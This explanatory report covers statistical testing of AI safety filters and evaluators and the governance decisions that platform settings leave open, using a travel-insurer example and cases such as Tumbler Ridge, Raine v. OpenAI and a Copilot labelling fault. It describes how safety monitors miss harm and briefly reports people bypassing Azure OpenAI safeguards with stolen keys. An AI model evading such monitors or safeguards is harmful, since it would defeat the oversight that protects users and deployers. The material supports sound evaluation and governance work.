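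The insurer would do better to ignore the evaluator and use its 3,100 human labels on randomly chosen answers. If 40 were harmful, the interval would be about 0.9% to 1.8%. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting an evaluator's rate gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, it does so only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, even if the evaluator scores an unlimited number of answers. At 99% for both, the range widens to between 1% and 99%. Even a very good evaluator therefore measures rare harm poorly, although it remains an inexpensive way to find answers that people should read.

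Other corrections can use the same labels more efficiently. The main alternative in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the evaluator's average error from its overall result. Suppose the evaluator flags 4% of 5,000 answers. In a random sample that people also label, it flags 4.4% and they find 1.6% harmful, so it overstates the rate by 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from 4% gives a corrected rate of 1.2%.

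Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues point out that it gives wrong results if the share of harmful answers in the calibration set differs from the share in the test. An insurer can therefore use prediction-powered inference if it labels a random sample of its test answers, but it needs the Rogan–Gladen correction if it adds extra harmful examples.

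Sometimes a deployer only needs to know whether the true rate of harmful answers is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a maximum flagged rate, then lowers the maximum to allow for uncertainty about the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose the insurer will accept a true rate below 2%, and has scored 500 answers and labelled 1,100 others, 100 of them harmful. By this method, the assistant passes if the evaluator flags at most 13 of the 500.

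A flawless assistant would get about 15 false flags, so it would pass only about a third of the time. With 5,000 scored answers the limit is 176 flags, so a flawless assistant would usually pass, since it would get about 150. An assistant with a true rate of 1.3% would still usually fail, although it meets the insurer's standard. These failures happen because the limit is set low enough that an assistant that doesn't meet the standard is rarely approved.

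### Using one model's error rates for another

Labelling would cost much less if the insurer could measure the evaluator's errors once and reuse the figures whenever it changed its model. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the evaluator makes mistakes equally often on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading the results can be when it doesn't.

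In Fiedler's study, two AI judges graded biology answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead under three methods. A negative number means Qwen was estimated to be ahead.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
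| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been wrongly confident that the weaker model was better. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide or more, too wide to help choose a model. Prediction-powered inference, also with separate labels for each model, ranked the models correctly but estimated the better model's lead at 13 to 15 points, which was too high.

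The shared correction failed because the judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. A judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is perfect. For Mistral Large, this number was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, a slight mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the result.

In mathematics, the judges were better, and there was only weak evidence that they treated the two models differently. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction still put Qwen 5.7 to 8.9 points ahead, again with intervals that excluded zero.

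These were quiz questions, and a judge may well make more consistent errors on obvious threats than on biology. But the insurer could easily run into a milder version of the problem. Suppose it measures a specificity of 0.97 on its current model, then switches to one that expresses more sympathy about injuries, and the evaluator mistakes more of the new model's harmless answers for violence. If specificity on those answers falls to 0.95 and the true rate is still 1.3%, correcting with the old error rates would give 3.9%, making the new model look three times as harmful as the old one.

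Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim if they are poor or differ between models. To follow this, the insurer would need new human labels before comparing two models.

### No failures in 500 tests

Suppose the evaluator made no errors, so none of the 500 answers was harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is *r* and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in 500 is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.6%. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%, which still allows up to about 6,000 harmful answers per million. For any test that finds no harmful answers, this 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

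The rate of harmful answers could be higher if the evaluator misses some of them. If it misses one in five, the upper limit on that rate rises to about 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a clean result would occur by luck. The middle column of the table assumes 520 independent tests, which is the number of harmful requests in the popular AdvBench set.

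| True rate of harm | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Tests needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur uses these figures to argue that safety tests have some value. A clean result from 520 tests is strong evidence that harm occurs less often than once in 100 answers, but almost no evidence about harm that occurs once in 10,000. The insurer could therefore learn a good deal from its 500 tests about a common fault, such as blaming victims in one answer out of 50, but very little about a rare one.

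Larger tests have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically turn up no failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not the rate itself. That limit would be about 0.15%. The paper's method makes the failure artificially common by reversing the effect of a model's extra training, then estimates how often it normally happens. An insurer that rents a hosted model probably couldn't use this method.

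The arithmetic also assumes that the test questions are independent. If the insurer's staff wrote 50 questions and reworded each one nine times, the answers to similar questions will tend to succeed or fail together. A standard adjustment, which Kaur treats as a first approximation, divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, 500 questions count as about 263 independent ones, and the limit after a test with no failures rises to roughly 1.1%.

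### One try per question

The insurer put each of its questions to the assistant only once, and a question that passed on Monday might fail on Tuesday.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this in November on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each made up of four slight variations. They ran each of 18 models six times on every question. The table shows how results for four of the models fall as the standard gets stricter.

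| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries out of four | Right on four tries at all four questions in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer in a family has to be right. Some drop in scores is inevitable, since one mistake in 16 answers fails the whole family. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

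A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the same family. For the twelve best models, most families with any failure had just one failed question out of four. A model's result on one wording is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

The exam doesn't test safety, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the insurer shouldn't expect its assistant to fail at these rates. But safety failures show a similar pattern. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times, and 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failures. A few prompts accounted for most of the failures, and some of those failed all three times. A short test that leaves out those prompts will find few or no failures.

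Suppose the assistant blames the injured man for the stabbing in one reply out of ten. Asking the question once would miss this 90% of the time, asking five times would miss it 59% of the time, and asking 30 times would miss it about 4% of the time. Repeating all 500 questions 30 times would be expensive, and new questions usually improve an estimate of the overall rate more than repeats do. The insurer could therefore repeat only the few dozen questions where a bad answer would do the most harm.

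Repeats also make it easy to confuse the share of prompts with a problem with the share of responses that are bad. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four problem cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and in one of the four cases about half of the responses were bad. Users receive individual responses, but the card gives only the share of prompts with a problem, and readers can't work out the share of bad responses from it. The insurer should record both.

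### Rare harms in live traffic

After launch, the insurer might run an evaluator on every live conversation and have staff review what it flags. Suppose that 100 messages in a million are harmful. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.90 that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags (0.9%) would be correct, so staff would read about 111 false alarms for each harmful message they found.

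The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common harm is. The table uses the same evaluator throughout.

| Share of messages that are harmful | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in many published tests | 99% |
| 8% | 89% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.01%, or 100 in a million | 0.9% |

A rate of 100 in a million is realistic for some serious problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company compares detecting these messages to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

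Some researchers now adjust their results for how rare harmful cases are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict that a model will act unethically, recalculates precision (the share of flags that are correct) as if 8% of cases were harmful. No monitor caught at least 75% of the harmful cases while keeping precision at 70% or higher. If only 100 in a million cases were harmful, precision would be far lower.

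The false positive rate may also change with the traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless messages from one public collection of conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from another collection. For the insurer, a rise from 1% to 3.6% would mean about 36,000 false alarms per million harmless messages instead of 10,000.

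Even a tiny error in the estimated specificity would make the true rate calculated from the flags badly wrong. In the example, 1.0089% of messages are flagged, and the calculation gives the true rate of 0.01%. If the insurer believed that specificity was 99.01% instead of 99%, the calculation would give 0.021%, more than twice the true rate. No calibration set of a realistic size could measure specificity that precisely.

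Live monitoring can still be worthwhile. The insurer could pass flagged messages to a more accurate second check, as Anthropic does with its weapons filter, and have staff read only the messages that the second check also flags. Finding the harmful messages that the evaluator misses is harder, because there are only 10 among the 989,911 it didn't flag. Reading 1,000 unflagged messages at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one harmful message. The insurer would learn more by regularly sending harmful test messages through the live system and counting how many the evaluator catches.

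### What no formula repairs

All of these calculations describe the rate of harm on questions like those in the test, and may not apply if customers ask different ones. Suppose 5% of the insurer's real conversations are about assaults and the assistant gives a harmful answer in half of them, but none of the 500 test questions are about assaults. The true rate is then at least 2.5%, four times the upper limit that the insurer calculated from its clean test. The insurer could have corrected for this by weighting the results by how often each subject comes up, but only if the test had included some conversations about assaults.

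Public test sets such as AdvBench are a poor basis for estimating what ordinary customers will experience. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of wording and meaning, prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The test sets' designers may have wanted this difference, since real attacks probably don't resemble ordinary messages either.

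An unrepresentative test can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's automated evaluations rated GPT-5's replies acceptable in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company chose examples that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The result therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users.

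A correction also can't account for a harm that the evaluator's definition leaves out, such as a false promise to pay for surgery. The choice of what to count can change the result a great deal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents in use by multiplying a failure rate by the expected number of queries, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, while the broadest also counts any failure to refuse and any gibberish. The insurer might want its own definition to include refusing to help someone who has been stabbed.

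Finally, a test result describes the system on the day of the test. Vendors change models, filters and evaluators, sometimes without the customer doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to exclude the older model from their results. A company whose software still requested the old model would have received answers from a model it had never tested. OpenAI warns that its measurements may not be comparable over time because the tools behind them keep changing.

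Rescoring saved answers can reveal a change in the evaluator, and the insurer can check the other parts of the system in the same way.

| What the insurer saves | What it reruns | Likely cause if the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Old customer messages | The filter | The filter |
| Old test questions | The assistant, with people reading the answers | The model, its instructions or its source documents |

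### A test the insurer can run

The insurer can replace most of the assumptions in these calculations with its own measurements. It should start by writing a one- or two-page policy that defines harmful messages and harmful answers and gives borderline examples, both harmful and acceptable. The policy should cover false promises of payment and unhelpful refusals as well as violence and self-harm. Without it, two employees may label the same answer differently because they apply different standards.

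Next, the insurer needs a representative sample. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* says that testing on data representative of a customer's own work is the only reliable way to know whether a model suits it. Before launch, the insurer could draw 2,000 messages at random from customers' chats with its human agents, with personal details removed. After launch, it could draw them from customers' chats with the assistant.

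A random sample will contain very few harmful messages, so staff should add about 200 from past complaints, red-team exercises and their own writing. They should keep these separate, because the random sample shows how often the filter blocks ordinary customers, while the added messages show how much harm it catches. If staff mix the two, the overall score will depend mainly on how many harmful messages they happened to add.

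Two people should label each message without seeing the other's verdict or the filter's, and a third should settle disagreements. At half a minute per label, 4,400 labels would take about 37 hours, plus time to settle disputes. Even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If the insurer's labellers agree no more often than that, some of the filter's apparent errors will come from gaps in the policy, and staff should rewrite the passages that cause the most disputes.

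The insurer should then calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each language, for messages that mention particular groups, and for subjects such as assault, illness and self-harm. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge is rarely equally reliable across all cases. They got more accurate failure rates by estimating the judge's errors separately for cases where it was more confident and cases where it was less confident.

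Small groups need more test examples than people tend to expect. If the filter catches all ten harmful Thai messages in a test, it could still be missing as many as 26% of harmful Thai messages overall. The filter would have to catch 59 out of 59 before the insurer could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. If staff can't find or write 59 examples, the report should give the number they tested along with the result.

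Once the labels exist, trying every threshold takes almost no extra work, because the filter's grades stay the same. The table shows invented results for a filter with three settings. The last two columns apply those results to a month with 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught (of 200) | Harmless messages blocked (of 2,000) | Harmless messages blocked per month | Harmful messages missed per month |
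|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 176 (88%) | 140 (7%) | About 7,000 | 12 |
| Medium | 150 (75%) | 24 (1.2%) | About 1,200 | 25 |
| High | 96 (48%) | 4 (0.2%) | About 200 | 52 |

Moving from Medium to Low would catch 13 more harmful messages a month and block about 5,800 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the messages are and what happens to a customer whose message the filter blocks.

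Testing the filter alone doesn't show how often the deployed system gives harmful answers, because the model also refuses some harmful requests. Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the filter catches 80 of the 100. If the filter catches the same share of the 10 requests the model would answer, it stops 8 and the other 2 get harmful answers. If all 80 are requests the model would have refused anyway, all 10 get harmful answers.

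The second case is plausible. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that, at every threshold, monitors flagged the requests a model refused more often than the ones it answered. The insurer should therefore send its labelled messages through the actual website, with the filters, the model and the source documents in place, and have people read the responses. For an agent, they also need to check what it did.

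The insurer should record exact counts, not just percentages, along with the policy's wording, the threshold, the number of tries per question, and the versions of the model, filter and evaluator. This would be better than common practice. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the number of harmful responses and the number tested.

The insurer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the source documents, a threshold or the policy, and also on a fixed schedule in case a vendor has made an unannounced change. A few hundred of the labelled messages would be enough for a monthly check, but a new model needs the full set. Staff should also replace some of the messages each time and keep some hidden from the team that adjusts the filter. Otherwise, that team could choose settings that work on the 2,200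 test messages but not on new customer messages.

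## Why is a configured platform not governance?

Suppose the insurer has tested its filter and knows roughly how many harmful messages each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would block. The platform will apply whichever threshold the insurer picks, but nobody at the insurer knows whose job it is to pick one.

### The argument and its weak points

The claim that a configured platform isn't governance rests on three premises:

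1. A filter, evaluator or permission system applies a rule that somebody has set.
2. Governing an AI system also means deciding which harms matter, what error rate is acceptable and for whom, who may change a setting, who answers a flag, who can stop the system, and how an injured person gets redress.
3. An organisation can configure a platform completely without making those decisions or giving anyone responsibility for them.

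If these claims are true, a fully configured platform doesn't show that an organisation governs its AI system. The tools could still be useful, or even necessary.

Vendors make some of these decisions through their defaults, so the first premise needs a qualification. When Microsoft chose four categories of harm and a medium threshold, it decided which harms its filters would try to detect and roughly which mistakes they would make. An insurer that keeps the defaults adopts those decisions. They may be good, but Microsoft made them for all its customers, without considering people who write to a travel insurer because someone has stabbed them.

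The third premise is easy to overstate, because configuring a platform is part of governance. Changing a threshold means choosing a new one, and giving an employee administrator rights assigns some authority. But configuration can be a very small part of governance. The insurer's staff have decided almost nothing, even though every default filter is on and every evaluator has returned a pass.

The second premise has a more serious weakness. If governance means assigning authority and responsibility, no software setting could count as governance, and the argument is true by definition. A vendor could fairly reply that customers care about preventing harm, whatever the arrangements for doing so are called. The argument is worth making only if systems fail in ways that better detection or different settings wouldn't have prevented.

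### Six decisions for the insurer

The table shows what a platform can do about each decision.

| Decision | Can the platform make it? | Can it record it? | Can it enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter | Only through the vendor's defaults | Yes, as settings or a written policy | Only for harms it can detect |
| What error rate is acceptable, and for whom | No, though a default threshold implies one | The threshold, but not the error rate | The threshold only |
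| Who may change a setting | No | Yes, with a log of changes | Yes, through access rights |
| Who answers a flag | No | Yes | It can send an alert, but can't ensure a good response |
| Who can stop the system | No | Yes | Yes, once someone gives the order or sets a trigger |
| How an injured person gets redress | No | Only the conversation and the tools' verdicts | No |

A platform can't enforce an error rate because a filter can't detect which of its own verdicts are wrong. The two kinds of error also affect different people. Over-blocking mostly affects customers who write about assaults and illness, while a miss might affect a suicidal traveller. The insurer may consider an overall false positive rate acceptable, then learn that the rate is much higher for gay customers. Someone has to decide whether that disparity is tolerable, and the threshold settings don't address it.

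A platform can restrict the right to change a setting to named accounts, but the insurer has to choose who gets that access. An engineer who receives complaints about blocked messages has a reason to loosen the filter, and a security manager has a reason to tighten it. The insurer might require the head of claims to approve changes in either direction, since a stricter filter can block messages from injured customers.

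Answering flags takes staff time. At Medium, the filter would block about 1,275 messages a month, 75 of them harmful. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 43 hours. At Low, it would block about 7,100, which would take nearly 240 hours to read. Choosing a threshold is therefore also a staffing decision, and an insurer that picks Low without hiring anyone will have a log that nobody reads. Reviews also need to be prompt, because if the traveller who asked about her sleeping tablets wrote on a Friday night, a review on Monday might be too late.

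The insurer could set the platform to shut down the assistant if the filter flags more than 50 messages in an hour. That would limit the damage from a coordinated attack. But an earthquake in a popular resort could produce as many flags, because hundreds of customers would be writing about injuries, and the assistant would go offline when they needed it most. Whoever can stop the system needs to know what customers will use instead, such as a telephone line with enough staff.

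Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the man with the stab wound that the insurer will pay for his surgery. He goes ahead, and the hospital sends him the bill. The platform may have saved the conversation, which would help him prove what the assistant told him, but it can't determine whether the insurer should honour the promise or who should hear his complaint. Redress for a blocked message can be much simpler, because the insurer writes the stock refusal and can include a telephone number that reaches a person.

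### What happens after a flag

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and reviewers considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI didn't report the account because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

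In this case the detector worked and people reviewed the account it flagged, so a different classifier threshold would not have changed the outcome. The crucial decision was the standard for calling the police. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, to cover users who may be dangerous even if they don't discuss a target, a means and a time. O'Leary writes that the company would report the same account today. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack.

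Detection did fail later, when the shooter used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the account only after her name became public. The company has promised to improve that system and to review its classifiers' thresholds periodically. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Survivors, witnesses and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence.

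A looser standard will probably also lead OpenAI to report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, objects that American companies made such decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to scrutinise them. Osman (2026) reported that Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. A more accurate classifier would reduce the number of harmless people reported for each dangerous one, but someone would still have to decide what number is acceptable.

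The facts are more contested in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents are suing the company. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They allege that the flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although the company could do this and already blocked requests for copyrighted text.

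OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers also argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. Families' lawsuits over ChatGPT were still before a San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

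Both sides' figures could be right, because a chatbot can suggest a helpline a hundred times without alerting a person, but they don't show what OpenAI should have done. Acting only on flags above 90% confidence would have covered 23 of the 377 messages, while acting on those above 50% would have covered 181. Ending the conversation might have left a suicidal teenager alone. The company could instead have passed it to a trained person or contacted his parents, but either would raise privacy questions. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. People at OpenAI had to choose that policy, which may be a sensible one.

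The complaint also alleges that the system missed the last image Adam uploaded, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk. A better procedure for answering flags wouldn't have helped, because the system didn't flag the image. Briefly reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimates severity.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT's model and runs the service, so in both cases one company controlled everything from the classifier to the response. An insurer that rents a model shouldn't assume the vendor's staff will read flagged messages from the insurer's customers, let alone phone a customer. The insurer could send the suicidal traveller's message to its own assistance line, but only if the people who answer that line have agreed to this and know what to do.

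### A correct setting that didn't work

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search and summarise a company's emails and documents. A company can label an email confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains. In early 2026, a software fault let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails despite such rules. The fault affected the Sent and Draft folders but not inboxes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

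Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft had announced a worldwide fix by late February. In the meantime, a company could have made a careful decision about confidential email, entered the right setting and still had no protection for some of its messages. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros didn't notice the problem at first, although Microsoft listed his organisation among those affected.

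Microsoft replied that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). A summary of an employee's own sent mail is indeed much less serious than a leak to a stranger. But the rule was about what Copilot could process, and Microsoft's reply doesn't address that. An insurer that had promised its customers that no AI system would process their medical reports would have broken that promise even if only authorised employees saw the summaries.

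Regular tests could have revealed the fault sooner, though a written policy wouldn't have prevented it. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a suitable test. The writer labelled an email about an invented project confidential, sent it, and then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot found the email but withheld its contents, as the rule required. The insurer could repeat this test every week with emails in different folders. Somebody would need to be responsible for running it and have the authority to switch Copilot off if it failed the test.

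### Stolen access keys

An access key is a string of characters that a program sends to show which customer it belongs to. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service to generate illicit content. After investigating, the company concluded that thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

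In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people over a scheme it attributes to a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that members altered what generative AI services could do and resold access to others, with instructions for making harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The amended complaint, as summarised in Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, alleges that the defendants combined stolen keys with technical ways round Microsoft's protections. Microsoft says that its terms prohibited all of this and that the people involved had to make deliberate efforts to bypass its safeguards.

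If the allegations are right, the customers' main problem was control of their keys. Suppose a developer at the insurer accidentally publishes a key in sample code. The platform treats a request made with that key as the insurer's own. The insurer's filter settings may be exactly as its staff left them, and reviewing them won't show that a stranger has been using its account.

The insurer therefore needs someone who knows where its keys are, replaces them regularly and watches for unusual use, such as thousands of generated images when its assistant only writes text. If a key leaks, that person may have to cancel it immediately, which could take the assistant offline. If they need a director's approval first, a key that leaks on a Sunday may stay active until Monday.

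This case also counts in the platform's favour. Microsoft found the misuse, investigated it and took the alleged operators to court. A travel insurer could hardly have done all that on its own.

### The case for platform enforcement

A defender of platforms could draw the opposite lesson from the Tumbler Ridge case, in which people decided not to call the police about an account that software had flagged. If human judgement was the weak point, adding more of it isn't an obvious remedy. People get tired, forget policies and leave the company, while a platform can apply the same rule to every message at any hour.

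Enforcement across a whole organisation makes this case much stronger. An insurer with 30 AI applications could write a policy and find that half its teams have ignored it. On Amazon's cloud, it can enforce a company-wide guardrail and permission rules for its agents, and these controls work even for teams that have never read the policy.

Platforms can also log who changed a setting and when. These logs, test results and lists of active guardrails give an auditor better evidence than a manager's memory. If the violence threshold changed last March, the insurer can find out from the log which account changed it.

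The argument for defaults is strongest for small deployers. Suppose a travel agency with six employees wants a similar assistant. Nobody there knows how to write a harm policy, and they won't produce 4,400 labels before launch. If the agency had to do both first, it might launch with no protection. The vendor's defaults give it filters that specialists built and maintain. Microsoft's rule that customers need approval to turn off the harm filters also protects the public from a careless deployer. The vendor is governing its customers through that rule, so even a deployer that has decided nothing has some governance around its system.

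These are good reasons to use platform controls, which are better than a memo at controlling who can change a setting. The defaults may provide most of the protection a small deployer needs if its assistant only gives opening hours and directions.

Mandatory controls don't show whether the enforced rule is right. Suppose an insurer's head of security makes the strictest violence setting mandatory for the whole company. A claimant who was stabbed now gets a stock refusal from every application. The claims team can't correct this by loosening the setting, because the platform applies the stricter control, and the compliance report shows no problems.

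A change log has a similar gap. It might show when an employee loosened the violence threshold, but not whether she had checked what the filter would then miss. The insurer could require her to record a reason in the platform, but someone with the authority to reverse the change would still have to read that reason.

Governance does not have to be elaborate. The agency's owner, who already has authority over the whole business, could write one page that covers what the assistant must not do, who reads blocked messages, who can switch it off and which number customers should call. Then she could send twenty test messages through the website. This might take an afternoon and would address several decisions that the default settings leave open.

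A vendor might offer an AI agent to respond to the flags as well. The agent could be better than a tired employee at recognising which messages need an urgent call, and it would be available all night. The insurer shouldn't rule this out just because a person traditionally does the job. But it would have to decide what the agent may do without approval, check how often the agent is wrong, and name someone responsible for its mistakes.

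### One vendor for the model, the filter and the evaluator

Buying all three from the same company means the parts work together, the insurer has one support team to call, and the vendor can fix model problems that its evaluator finds. But the filter and the evaluator may share a classifier and so miss the same things, and AI judges may slightly favour answers from their own model family.

The vendor also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money when customers launch systems built on its model, and its evaluator helps them decide whether to launch. Even if nobody rigs the results, the vendor has to choose the test questions, the passing score and the figures to publish, and it benefits when those choices make its model look good.

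Citing OpenAI's published results, the lawyers in the Raine case allege that the company tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, on which it scored 100% in a category covering self-harm instructions. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results from conversations with several turns, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5% in the same category. By then, GPT-4o had been available for almost 15 months. That month, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

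Edelson PC argues that the earlier tests created an illusion of perfect safety, but the figures alone don't support a claim that strong. OpenAI published the lower score itself, and the newer test may also have used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, OpenAI chose which test to run, and a customer who saw only the 100% score would have had little reason to suspect a problem with long conversations.

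Vendors also have reasons to be candid. A customer whose assistant harms someone may switch vendors, and Microsoft's transparency note discloses several weaknesses that a purely self-interested company might have left out. Outside testers aren't always neutral either, since some sell competing filters.

The insurer could replace the vendor's evaluator with one from another company, which would reduce the risk of shared errors. It would gain more by writing the test questions itself, having its own staff label a sample of the answers, and setting the passing score before it sees the results. It could then keep the convenience of a single vendor without relying on that vendor's evaluation of its own model.

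The insurer has its own conflicts of interest. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching in June shouldn't decide alone whether the assistant has passed. The head of claims might be a better choice, because her team will deal with the customers if the assistant makes false promises.

The vendor may also hold the evidence that an injured person needs. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI and Altman fought to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, citing privacy law in British Columbia, the police investigation and a US law on electronic communications. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California found that they hadn't shown compelling reasons to keep the logs sealed, The Canadian Press reports. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

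OpenAI is also challenging a separate order to produce documents, the office of British Columbia's privacy commissioner announced in October. The commissioner is investigating the company's role, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI may have had legitimate concerns in both disputes, since chat logs can be extremely private. But an insurer that leaves all its records with a vendor could have to wait for them before it can answer a customer. As far as privacy rules allow, the insurer should keep its own copy of each conversation, the filter's verdict and the versions of the model and settings in use. If the injured man complains that the assistant promised to pay for his surgery, the claims team can then look up what the assistant told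 him.

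## What do contracts, standards and laws require beyond the tool?

Others besides the claims team may want the insurer's records. Microsoft can ask for a test report before it defends the insurer in a copyright case, an auditor can ask who reads the blocked messages, and a court can ask what the assistant promised the man with the stab wound. The insurer couldn't answer most of these questions from its filter settings.

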